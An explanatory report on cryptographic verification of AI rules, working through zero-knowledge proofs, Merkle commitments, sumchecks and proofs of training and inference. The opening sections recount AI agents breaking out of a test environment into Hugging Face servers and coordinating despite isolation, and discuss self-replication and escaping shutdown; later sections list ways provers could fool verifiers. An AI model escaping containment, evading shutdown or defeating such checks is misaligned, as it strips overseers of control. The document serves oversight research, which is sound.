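# Privacy-preserving cryptography for enforcing rules on AI computing and AI agents

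## What would have to be checked, and why not simply watch everything?

Privacy-preserving verification methods let one party show another that it followed a rule about computing, without handing over the data behind the claim. In AI governance, the party making the claim, called the prover, is usually a company that trains or runs AI models, or a state that answers for the companies on its territory. The party checking the claim, called the verifier, may be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a rival state. The four most discussed tools are zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics; remote attestation and confidential computing, which rely on security features inside processors; and selective-disclosure credentials, which are signed digital documents that let the holder prove one fact and keep the others private.

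### The worry and the proposed rules

Much of the current interest comes from the worry that AI systems could run and copy themselves on hardware that nobody supervises. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, described how this might happen in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). In his scenario, an AI agent, a model that takes actions on computers as well as answering questions, arranges to run on outside hardware, and its developer can then no longer switch it off.

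In 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents took part, and they found a way to coordinate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes such break-ins and breakouts from full escape, which remains hypothetical. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told reporters that the agents did what their training rewarded and that the security of the test environment was very lax. His explanation makes the incident less dramatic, but the case for outside checks remains, since they could catch lax containment.

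Evidence on self-copying is more mixed. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that measure how well models can replicate on their own. They concluded that five leading models of the time posed no credible threat, though the models succeeded at many components of replication. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models may be only months away from spreading across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). In their tests at Anthropic, a model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models still made mistakes when they had to carry out all the steps in sequence. Stronger models completed the sequence, but in simplified tests that left out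 some security steps (KSL, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*).

One group of proposals would license large-scale computing or the models it produces. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in July 2026 the US government was close to finishing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and the administration had not released its text. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported on and independently audited.

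Other proposals concern agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the US standards agency NIST write standards for organisations that deploy them. These would include a continuous inventory of all agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Gottheimer said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. Relying on lawsuits makes it more important to know who owns an agent, because a lawsuit needs a defendant.

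### Five claims

To enforce these rules, someone has to check whether certain claims are true. Five claims come up repeatedly, and the most direct evidence for each is something the prover has good reason to keep private.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it directly | What that evidence gives away |
|---|---|---|
| A training run stayed below a compute threshold | Model size, training data, code, records of chip use | The developer's main trade secrets |
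| A chip is where its owner says it is | Inspection of the site, or signals from the chip | The location and size of data centres |
| The model now serving users is the one that passed its tests | The model's weights (its parameters), with samples of its inputs and outputs | The weights themselves, and users' conversations |
| Safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, are switched on | The running software, and the requests it handled | Users' conversations, and hints for evading the filter |
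| An agent has a responsible owner | The owner's name and authorisation | Who uses which agent, and for what |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add to this list rules on disclosure, benefit-sharing and military models, among others. They observe that, whatever the rule, most of the work is finding out which models, data and code someone really used.

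Training compute is the claim with the clearest numbers. It counts the arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer, once training has used more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. For an ordinary language model a fair estimate is

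operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, under the EU line. Double the text and the figure becomes 1.2 × 10^25, over it.

Compute is a proxy for danger, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says only that it is sometimes a good one. By the same formula, training a nine-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the EU figure. Zhou and Freeman worry about models of that size. Licensing large training runs would do nothing about a small model on a television box, so the case for identifying agents does not depend on the case for licensing compute.

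### How people check these claims now

Most of what outsiders know about AI development comes from the developers, and their reporting is patchy. In October 2026, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still only proposing that firms disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Outside auditors provide a second check, but their access is usually limited. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that developers generally give evaluators "black box" access, meaning they can question a model and read its replies but cannot inspect its training data, algorithms or weights. Baker and colleagues describe three limits of testing a public product. The tests do not cover models that a company runs only in private. A dishonest company might recognise the testers from their prompts or network addresses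 and send them better-behaved answers. Testers also cannot tell from a model's behaviour alone how the company trained it.

Going on site helps. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed how the agents had behaved, but the harm was already done. Bank supervisors have long stationed resident examiners inside large banks, and an examiner stationed at an AI developer would have something like an employee's view of the work as it happens. For hardware, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and putting up cameras.

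Human inspectors pose a risk because they remember what they see. Harack contrasts them with a checking program, which both sides can read down to the last byte to confirm that it keeps nothing beyond the result. Nobody can check a person that way. A company might accept the risk from an auditor under contract, but a state is less likely to accept it from a rival's officials.

### What full logging would collect

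A verifier who did not want to rely on anyone's word could demand a complete record, though none of the bills above requires one.

Prompt logs would contain every request, reply and attached file in full, including medical questions, legal drafts, unreleased software and much that people would not tell a friend. Workload logs would show what the chips were doing. Their contents might resemble what Baker and colleagues say a prover would declare under a serious agreement: model weights, training and usage data, training code, intermediate results and figures on how heavily the hardware was used. The researchers want confidentiality-preserving technology to protect all of it. Identity logs would connect the prompts and workloads to people through account names, payment details and network addresses. For agents, they would also record who gave the instructions and which systems the agent touched.

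Each of these is sensitive alone, and together they would show who asked what and when, and what an agent then did on their behalf. Whoever held the archive could use it for mass surveillance, and a thief who copied it would have the weights of every model it covered. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power.

Some people consider this loss of privacy necessary for safety. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes them as accepting a "freedom tax" and thinks we may not have to choose between privacy and verification. She proposes that a verifier confirm that every request has to pass through the required filter, without reading the requests. Logging also has a more practical problem, which is that the operator of the machines writes the log. Tamper-proofing prevents anyone from editing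 an entry afterwards, but it cannot force the operator to make the entry.

### Committing to a file and revealing one line

Cryptography can make later changes to a record detectable without disclosing the record. The basic tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

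A commitment uses a hash to pin data down while hiding it. Suppose a developer keeps a four-line record of a training run:

1. Model: Heron
2. Data: collection 12
3. Operations: 6 × 10^24
4. Finished: 3 March

Hashing the bare lines would be unsafe, because an outsider could guess likely values, hash the guesses and look for a match. So the developer first attaches a long random number to each line. Call these numbers r1 to r4, and write H for the hash function. Then

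- h1 = H(r1, line 1), and likewise h2, h3 and h4;
- a = H(h1, h2) and b = H(h3, h4);
- root = H(a, b).

This arrangement is a Merkle tree, and the root commits the developer to all four lines. The developer sends the root to a regulator on 4 March and keeps the file.

A year later the regulator asks how large the run was. The developer sends line 3 together with r3, h4 and a. The regulator computes h3 from the line, then b, then the root, and compares the result with the value from the previous March. If they match, line 3 is what the developer wrote at the time, and the other three lines stay hidden. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so revealing one line out of a million takes only about twenty hashes.

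The developer digitally signs the root with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the root has not changed since, so the developer cannot later deny having signed it.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does not have to show even line 3. The regulator only needs to know that the number is below 10^25, and the developer can prove this about the committed line without revealing the number or anything else. If the claim were false, the chance of producing a proof that passes would be negligible.

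If the developer wrote a false number in March, the root would still match, the signature would be valid and the proof would pass.

### Accurate, compliant, complete

For that reason, Baker and colleagues split verification into separate questions. The first is whether the declaration is accurate, meaning that the prover did the training or ran the model as described. The second is whether the declared activity complies with the rule, since an accurate declaration can still describe a violation, such as training on prohibited biological sequences. The third is whether the declaration is complete, since a prover can hide work on computers that the verifier knows about or on ones it doesn't.

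The same split applies to agents. A hospital might hold a valid ownership record for every agent in its inventory and still have unlisted agents on its network. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act say that organisations often have no reliable way to count unauthorised agents.

A regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will pick the easiest route. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of false declarations and 90% of declared violations, but only 20% of hidden data centres. A determined cheat will build a hidden data centre and go undetected four times in five, however good the checks on declarations are. The weakest check is only an approximate guide because, as Baker and colleagues add, a prover might also spread small violations across several categories. Cryptography is most useful for checking accuracy and compliance. It helps much less with completeness, since a proof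 can only cover data that somebody has put forward.

### Who might cheat

How strong a check has to be depends on who is trying to defeat it. The mildest case is a firm that cuts corners, for example by skipping a test, turning off a slow filter or understating the size of a training run. Baker and colleagues cite reports of AI companies that rushed releases, fell short of safety commitments and suppressed whistleblowers. Such a firm controls its own software and staff, but it usually buys its chips from someone else. A signed report from the chip about the software it loaded, known as remote attestation, is therefore somewhat trustworthy, because the firm cannot easily forge the manufacturer's key.

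That support is lost if the chip vendor colludes. The vendor puts a secret key into each chip and vouches for it with a certificate. Without the certificate, as Gloria Z explains, a verifier knows only that some key signed a hash. A dishonest vendor could certify keys that belong to no real chip, or build a backdoor into its chips. Zero-knowledge proofs are less vulnerable to a dishonest vendor because the verifier checks the mathematics on its own machine and doesn't have to trust the maker of the prover's chips.

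A state that cheats can do all of this at once. It can give orders to the firm and the vendor, have its intelligence services extract keys, build secret data centres and pressure potential whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart take this as their main case, and suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They find that most of the mechanisms still need years of research, although physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. Harack thinks today's confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it.

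## How does a zero-knowledge proof show that an AI computation followed a rule?

A zero-knowledge proof can easily show that one committed number lies below 10^25. Showing that a model with billions of parameters produced a particular reply is much harder, because the proof has to cover every multiplication in the computation.

Suppose a regulator has tested a model and wants to know whether the same model is now answering the public. During the tests, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Later it attaches a proof to each reply. The proof shows, roughly, that there are weights that match this commitment and that running them on this prompt gives this reply. A user can check the proof on an ordinary computer and learns nothing else about the weights.

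To prove that a computation followed a rule, the prover includes the rule in the statement being proved. If a rule requires a filter on dangerous requests, the statement must include the claim that a committed filter examined the prompt and let it through. If only approved models may serve the public, the regulator publishes a list of approved commitments and the developer proves that its model's commitment is on the list.

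### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems work on equations between whole numbers, so the prover first has to rewrite the model as such equations. The numbers belong to a finite field, which in the simplest case is the set of remainders after division by a prime. With the prime 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 leaves a remainder of 13.

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step. Most provers replace these with scaled integers. At a scale of 100, 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.52 becomes 52. Their product, 1,924, must be divided by 100 and rounded down to 19 to return to the same scale. Rounding is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the prover supplies the remainder, 24, and shows that 1,924 = 19 × 100 + 24 and that 24 lies between 0 and 99.

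A full model needs an enormous number of such equations. The prover has to produce values for all the intermediate numbers, called the witness, and convince the verifier that they satisfy every equation. A zkVM can translate ordinary software into equations automatically. It is a virtual machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof that a program ran correctly. Neural networks usually get purpose-built proof systems because their arithmetic is so repetitive. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes commitments, sumchecks and lookups as the dominant building blocks of these systems.

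### A sumcheck by hand

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products of two numbers. A sumcheck proves that such a sum is correct without the verifier having to add it up.

Take four secret weights, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four inputs that the verifier knows, 2, 3, 2 and 4. The prover claims that

1×2 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 5×4 = 34.

Label the four positions with two bits: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Two simple formulas then reproduce the lists:

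- weights: W(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy
- inputs: V(x, y) = 2 + y + xy

For example, W(1,0) is 3, the third weight. The claim is now that W × V sums to 34 over the four positions. The formulas also have values at points outside the list, such as (2,3), and the verifier uses these values to catch lies. All arithmetic is modulo 97.

1. The prover adds up over y only and leaves x open. It sends the result, g(x) = 8 + 15x + 3x². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 26 = 34.
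2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 2, and computes g(2) = 50. The prover must now show that W(2,0)×V(2,0) + W(2,1)×V(2,1) = 50.
3. The prover sends h(y) = 10 + 21y + 9y². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 40 = 50.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, and computes h(3) = 154, which is 57 modulo 97. Only one claim remains: W(2,3) × V(2,3) = 57.

The verifier computes V(2,3) = 11 from the inputs. The prover supplies W(2,3) = 14, with evidence that this value is consistent with the committed weights. Since 14 × 11 = 154, which is 57 modulo 97, the verifier accepts.

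If the prover had claimed 35, it would have needed a different first formula, such as 8 + 16x + 3x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 35. That formula agrees with the true one only at x = 0. At x = 2 it gives 52, so the prover would have to defend another false number in the next round, and the last multiplication would expose it. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so a cheating prover has at most a 2 in 97 chance of escaping detection in each round, or about 4% over both rounds. Many real systems use numbers about 256 bits long, which makes the chance negligible.

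Doubling the length of the sum adds only one round, so a sum of a million terms takes twenty rounds. The prover must still process every term, but the verifier's work barely grows. To check a whole matrix product, the verifier picks a random point that combines all the product's entries into one number, and a single sumcheck then checks them all. In a model with many layers, the verifier doesn't know the inputs to the later layers, so the value of V becomes a new claim about the layer before. This process repeats layer by layer, from the reply back to the prompt.

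This exchange leaks information about the weights, because the numbers 8, 15 and 3 depend on them. A zero-knowledge version masks these numbers with random values that the prover commits to beforehand. In most systems, the prover also replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes of everything it has sent so far. This removes the back-and-forth and produces a single file that anyone can check later.

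### Lookups and openings

Between the matrix products, a model applies functions such as exponentials and square roots. These are hard to write as additions and multiplications, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) lists them among the steps that take a lot of computation. The usual solution is a table. If a function takes 8-bit inputs, the parties can list all 256 correct input-output pairs in advance, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

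One common method turns each pair into a single number, picks a random r and proves that

sum of 1 / (r − used pair) = sum of (times used) / (r − table row).

The left side has a term for each use of the function, and the right side has a term for each row of the table. A made-up pair adds a term to the left side that the right side can match only with tiny probability. The computation required grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

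The prover still has to show that W(2,3) is 14. A plain Merkle tree could reveal the third weight, but W(2,3) is a mixture of all the weights. Some systems therefore expand the weights with an error-correcting code before building the tree, so that checks at a few random positions tie the value to the whole committed set. Others replace the tree with a fingerprint made from points on an elliptic curve. Xia and colleagues tried both on the same block of a model. The tree-based proof was about seven times larger, but the prover finished in 9.3 seconds instead of about 14. The two versions also used different number fields, so the choice of commitment may not explain the whole difference.

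### Why proving costs more than computing

AI chips get their speed from low-precision arithmetic, on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Proof systems calculate with field elements of 31 to 64 bits, or about 256 bits in the elliptic-curve systems, and a single 256-bit multiplication requires many smaller multiplications. Until very recently, provers did not use tensor cores, the part of a GPU (the usual AI chip) that does fast matrix arithmetic.

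The volume of data matters as much. When a model answers a prompt, it can discard most intermediate values right after using them. A prover has to keep or recreate them all, commit to them and open them later. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

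Memory therefore limits which computations can be proved. In their tests, a step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed 45 gigabytes, too much for a 40-gigabyte GPU, and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. DeepProve, a system for proving whole generated texts, used 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory to run a model with only 0.27 billion parameters on a 1,024-token prompt and prove the result.

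Opening the commitment to the seven-billion-parameter model's weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, so longer inputs spread that time over more tokens. Opening the intermediate values took 6 seconds for the 64-token input and 55 seconds for the 2,048-token input.

### What the measurements show

zkLLM, one of the first provers for large language models, took a reported 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, or about 0.39 seconds per token. When Xia and colleagues ran a later public version of the code on a seven-billion-parameter model, one layer took 47.8 seconds, which implies about 25 minutes for all 32. Proving a layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. They also tried four software improvements, which reduced the proving time only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

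DeepProve proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, both very small models, on servers without GPUs. Xia and colleagues measured 57 tokens a minute at one setting, close to the 64 that DeepProve's developers had reported for it.

Fine-tuning takes longer to prove. VeriLoRA proves steps of low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, its developers reported that proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as running the step without a proof. Xia and colleagues found a larger gap on their own machine, from 5,000 times with short inputs to 11,000 times with long ones. Checking the proof took 12 to 47 seconds.

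These figures come from different chips, models and security settings, so only large differences between them are meaningful. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than plain inference (running a trained model).

### Where the 53 tokens a second comes from

The table compiled by Xia and colleagues includes a prover that runs at 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100, a newer Nvidia GPU. That is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, on a model more than twice as large. The figure comes from a blog post by Attestable, the company that built the prover.

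noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* sets out what the post covers. The model was Gemma 4 31B and the test used one sequence of 16,000 tokens, the longest the system supports. At 53 tokens a second, that takes about five minutes to prove. The proofs were 4 to 8 megabytes, and checking one took less than a second. Attestable converted the matrix products to 8-bit integers and kept the non-linear steps in floating point. A valid proof would therefore show that this converted version of Gemma processed the sequence, which is slightly different from showing that the original did. The company itself described the results as alpha, meaning early. It did not name its proof system or publish an analysis of its security, and as of August 2026 outsiders had no way to rerun the test.

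It is less clear whether the system hides the weights. Vultr's *Gemma 4 31B IT* lists Gemma 4 31B under an open licence, so this test had no secret weights to protect. The claim that Attestable's proofs keep weights private appears in DoNews' *Attestable获3000万美元种子轮融资* (2026), a short news item written by an AI model. Calling a product "zero-knowledge" doesn't establish that it hides the weights, because some prototypes in this field leave out the hiding to save time. Until Attestable publishes its protocol, the 53 tokens a second is evidence only of its speed.

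FlashProve, released in November 2026, has better documentation. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and published the code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the prover's work depends on the smaller number. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment then serves about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, adds that the proofs reveal nothing about the weights, that a request can have at most 1,024 tokens, and that the speed falls to 17 tokens a second when the prover handles one request at a time instead of 24.

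Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as answering, which is too much for every reply. A provider could instead prove one reply in a thousand, chosen at random after it has sent its answers, which would add about 7% to its GPU time. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, a hundred such checks would have a 63% chance of exposing it, and five hundred would have a 99% chance.

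### The model in the proof and the model in use

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that systems like zkLLM and FlashProve prove the computation of an integer copy of the model, while the provider serves customers from a floating-point version. On long texts, the two versions can produce different words, which leaves an honest provider without a valid proof for the reply it sent. The failure also leaks information, because whether the two versions agree depends on hidden values inside the model.

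Song's alternative commits to the model as it really runs and checks a random sample of its operations, allowing for rounding. By default, it checks 315 samples per reply, and a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, cause errors in far more than half of the operations. Lowering the share a provider could skip to 10% would take 2,073 samples, 6.6 times as many.

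So far the tests are small. With a lighter setting of 153 samples, one proof for a model of 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song says the argument that this faster version hides everything it should is still unfinished. The system would be a reasonable choice for a regulator who wants to detect wholesale substitution, but a poor one where a small change matters, such as one altered line of an agent's instructions.

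### Fifteen trillion tokens

Checking replies is one thing, and checking how a company trained a model is another, because training involves far more tokens. Take a run on 15 trillion tokens and count only the forward passes, in which the model reads the text and makes its predictions. At zkLLM's rate,

0.39 seconds × 15 trillion = 5.85 trillion seconds ≈ 185,000 years

on a single GPU. With 100,000 GPUs, the proof would take almost two years. By the formula of six operations per parameter and token, training the 13-billion-parameter model would itself take roughly 300 GPU-years on the same type of chip, if it ran at 40% of its peak speed.

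The newer systems bring the sum down a long way:

| System | Model | GPU | Tokens proved per second | GPU-years for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2.6 | 185,000 |
| Attestable | 31 billion parameters | H100 | 53 | 9,000 |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | H100 | 110 | 4,300 |

At FlashProve's rate, 100,000 GPUs would need about 16 days to prove the forward passes of a training run of this size. That is about 35 times the GPU time of the whole training run, which takes something like 120 GPU-years on H100s for a model with 17 billion active parameters. FlashProve does not cover the backward passes, which calculate how to adjust the weights and take about twice as much arithmetic as the forward passes. Because proving everything would take so much computation, proposals for large training runs have the prover commit to everything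 but prove only random samples.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only its statement, so a valid proof of a badly chosen statement has little value. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the declared architecture and number of parameters but picks weights that make most of the computation trivial. The model then behaves like a much smaller one, and the proof still passes. To prevent this, the regulator needs to tie the commitment to something it has examined, such as the model that passed its tests.

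The same limit applies to inputs. A developer can prove that it trained on a committed dataset and that a committed program found no prohibited biological sequences in it, but the proof is valid even if the program misses half of them. If an agent reads a false web page, its developer can still prove that the agent processed the page correctly. Song explicitly excludes the truth of such outside material from his system's guarantees. A proof also can't show whether 10^25 operations was a sensible threshold for a government to set.

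A proof also reveals nothing about a company's other computing. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help to check rules on the pace of AI development. Razzaq explains that a regulator could confirm that hardware is serving users, and so is not training a new model. But Song points out that a proof from his own system shows that the provider holds a correct record of a computation, not which GPU did the work. A company could give the regulator valid proofs of the inference it runs in one building while training a new model in another. To use proofs to check for training, a regulator would need to know how many chips the company has and how much work each can do.

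### When the answer comes from outside

Some checks depend on information that equations can't supply, such as a doctor's judgement, a laboratory test or the current content of a website. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) models such a source as an oracle, a function that the prover and the verifier can both query but whose workings neither can see. The paper proves that no zero-knowledge proof system of the usual kind can cover every computation that relies on an oracle, even if the verifier is allowed any reasonable amount of time.

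One example is a company that wants to convince a partner that it has designed a drug molecule that passes every test, without revealing the molecule's structure. The mathematical version is a huge table. Each row is a possible molecule, each column is a test, and each result is a random 0 or 1, where 0 means a pass. The company claims to know a row of all zeros. Anyone who asks for a result has to name the row.

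About 37% of the time, the table has no such row. A cheating company can then pick any row, pretend that its entries are all zero and follow the honest procedure. It sends exactly the messages an honest company would send if that row really were all zeros. The two situations differ only in that row, so the partner can tell them apart only by asking the oracle about it. A partner who can catch the cheat must therefore also ask about the right row when the company is honest, and so learns the secret.

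The theorem rules out a general method, but not every individual case. For example, if the questions reveal nothing, the partner can ask them itself. The theorem applies even to a privacy requirement weaker than zero knowledge, under which the partner may learn something about the molecule but not its whole structure. It also extends to debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

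Signatures avoid this problem. If the laboratory signs each question together with its answer, the company can prove that it holds correctly signed results for a molecule that passed every test, without revealing the molecule or the results. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every computation of this type and needs only a secure hash function. The partner doesn't have to contact the laboratory.

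The verifier does have to trust the laboratory, which sees every question and could sign a false result or lose its key. A human reviewer could sign in the same way, for instance under a rule that someone must approve an AI agent's riskier actions. The proof would show that the reviewer signed, but not that they read what they signed. For databases and other digital sources, Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could provide and sign the answers, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip maker again.

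## Could zero-knowledge proofs cover a frontier training run?

Researchers who study AI governance have mostly doubted that zero-knowledge proofs could cover a frontier training run. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving an AI computation takes about 500,000 times as much computing as running it. They also pointed out that existing proofs did not hide a model's architecture (the type, number and size of its layers), which developers often treat as a trade secret.

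The 500,000 figure comes from a quick calculation about inference, not training. It compares zkLLM's 803-second proof for a 13-billion-parameter model with ordinary software, which generates 668 tokens a second with a model of that size on the same type of GPU. Multiplying 803 by 668 gives about 536,000, which would be the ratio of proving time to running time only if the proof covered a single token. It covered 2,048 tokens, so the ratio is about 260.

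Even by the corrected figure, a full proof would cost hundreds of times as much as the run, which rules out proving everything. The objection about architecture was also fair. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, because the public program that checks the proof contains it.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang replied in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that both problems come from the way people have built these proofs so far. They propose proving only small random samples of a run, in the number formats that GPUs actually use, and keeping the architecture secret. Nobody has built the whole system. The design covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only for dense models, which use all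 their parameters for every token.

### From commitment to proof

Before training starts, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of the training procedure. The specification lists every operation in a training step, with its dimensions and number format, and the order in which machines exchange data. The auditor receives only the specification's hash. The public checking program reads the specification as a secret input, so one program works for any model and contains no trade secrets. The auditor could still work out the number of layers and the model's rough size.

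The developer also has to make training repeatable, bit for bit. GPUs round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs normally add partial results in whatever order they arrive, so two honest runs of the same step can differ slightly, and their hashes then differ completely. To prevent this, the developer has to impose a fixed order, which slows the GPUs down.

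At every training step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer, including the layer's input and output. The developer publishes the Merkle roots in a chain where each entry also commits the developer to all the earlier ones.

A dishonest developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. To detect this, the auditor installs network taps, passive devices that hash the traffic between servers. If the traffic doesn't match the values the developer committed to, the proof fails. Early adopters could instead use programmable network cards that sign their own reports, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider these weaker against a well-resourced cheater.

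The auditor commits to a secret random number before training and reveals it only once the chain of hashes can no longer change. The number determines which steps, layers and values the developer must prove. A developer who knew it in advance could cheat everywhere else. To produce the proofs, the developer needs the weights from each selected step. One copy takes about 810 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters, so copies from the last hundred steps fill 81 terabytes. Copies from every step of a 100,000-step run would fill 81 petabytes, but the developer can avoid storing them all if it can recreate old weights exactly from occasional backups.

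The developer then reruns the selected step on its GPUs and feeds the intermediate values into a zkVM. The zkVM checks these values against the published hashes and recomputes only a random selection of entries from each matrix product, using special circuits for the GPU's number formats. A 16-bit number on a GPU consists of a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. All three are whole numbers, so equations can describe how the GPU multiplies, adds and rounds.

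Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. A sumcheck would need far fewer, but it requires exact arithmetic, so it fails when results are rounded. Checking 4,605 random entries in each matrix product leaves about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the entries.

### Enforcing a compute threshold

At the start of the run, a genesis proof links the specification to the GPUs' actual computation. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, the developer trains on them for one step, and the zkVM proves that the step followed the specification. Later, step proofs show that randomly selected steps also followed the specification and that each led from one set of committed weights to the next.

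A running attestation adds a limit that the developer declares in advance, such as a maximum number of operations. Each step proof then carries a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t ≤ declared maximum.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. If the run were divided into 100,000 equal steps, each would take 3.8 × 10^20 operations. If Meta had declared a maximum of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, the running total would have passed the limit at step 26,316, and the zkVM could not have produced a valid proof for that step or any later one.

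A developer who falsely claims to be under a threshold has to hide a bigger model, more steps or more data. Wider layers would give the Merkle tree of the weights a different shape from the one in the specification, so the genesis proof would fail. Extra layers would break the chain of hashes between the last declared layer and the model's output. Extra steps would show up on the network taps as more rounds of traffic than the developer declared.

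Random checks of training steps would reveal extra data. A developer who secretly doubles the data has to use undeclared text in half of the steps, so seven checks have a 99% chance of finding one. If the developer secretly adds 10% more data, it would take 49 checks to have the same chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that enforcing a compute threshold this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run with a budget of $100 million.

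The weak point in this argument is the origin of the weights. The design does not yet prove that the initial weights were random, which the researchers leave to a future upgrade. A developer could therefore train a model elsewhere for months and enter the result as the starting point. A developer could also swap in weights from a secret run halfway through, which would falsify only one step. For now, the running total would limit the computing on the monitored machines, but the finished model could still contain the results of other computing.

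### Two to ten per cent

For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the team arrives at these costs:

| Item | Share of a $100 million training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight GPUs |
| Hashing during the run | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for optimised software; a trial version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
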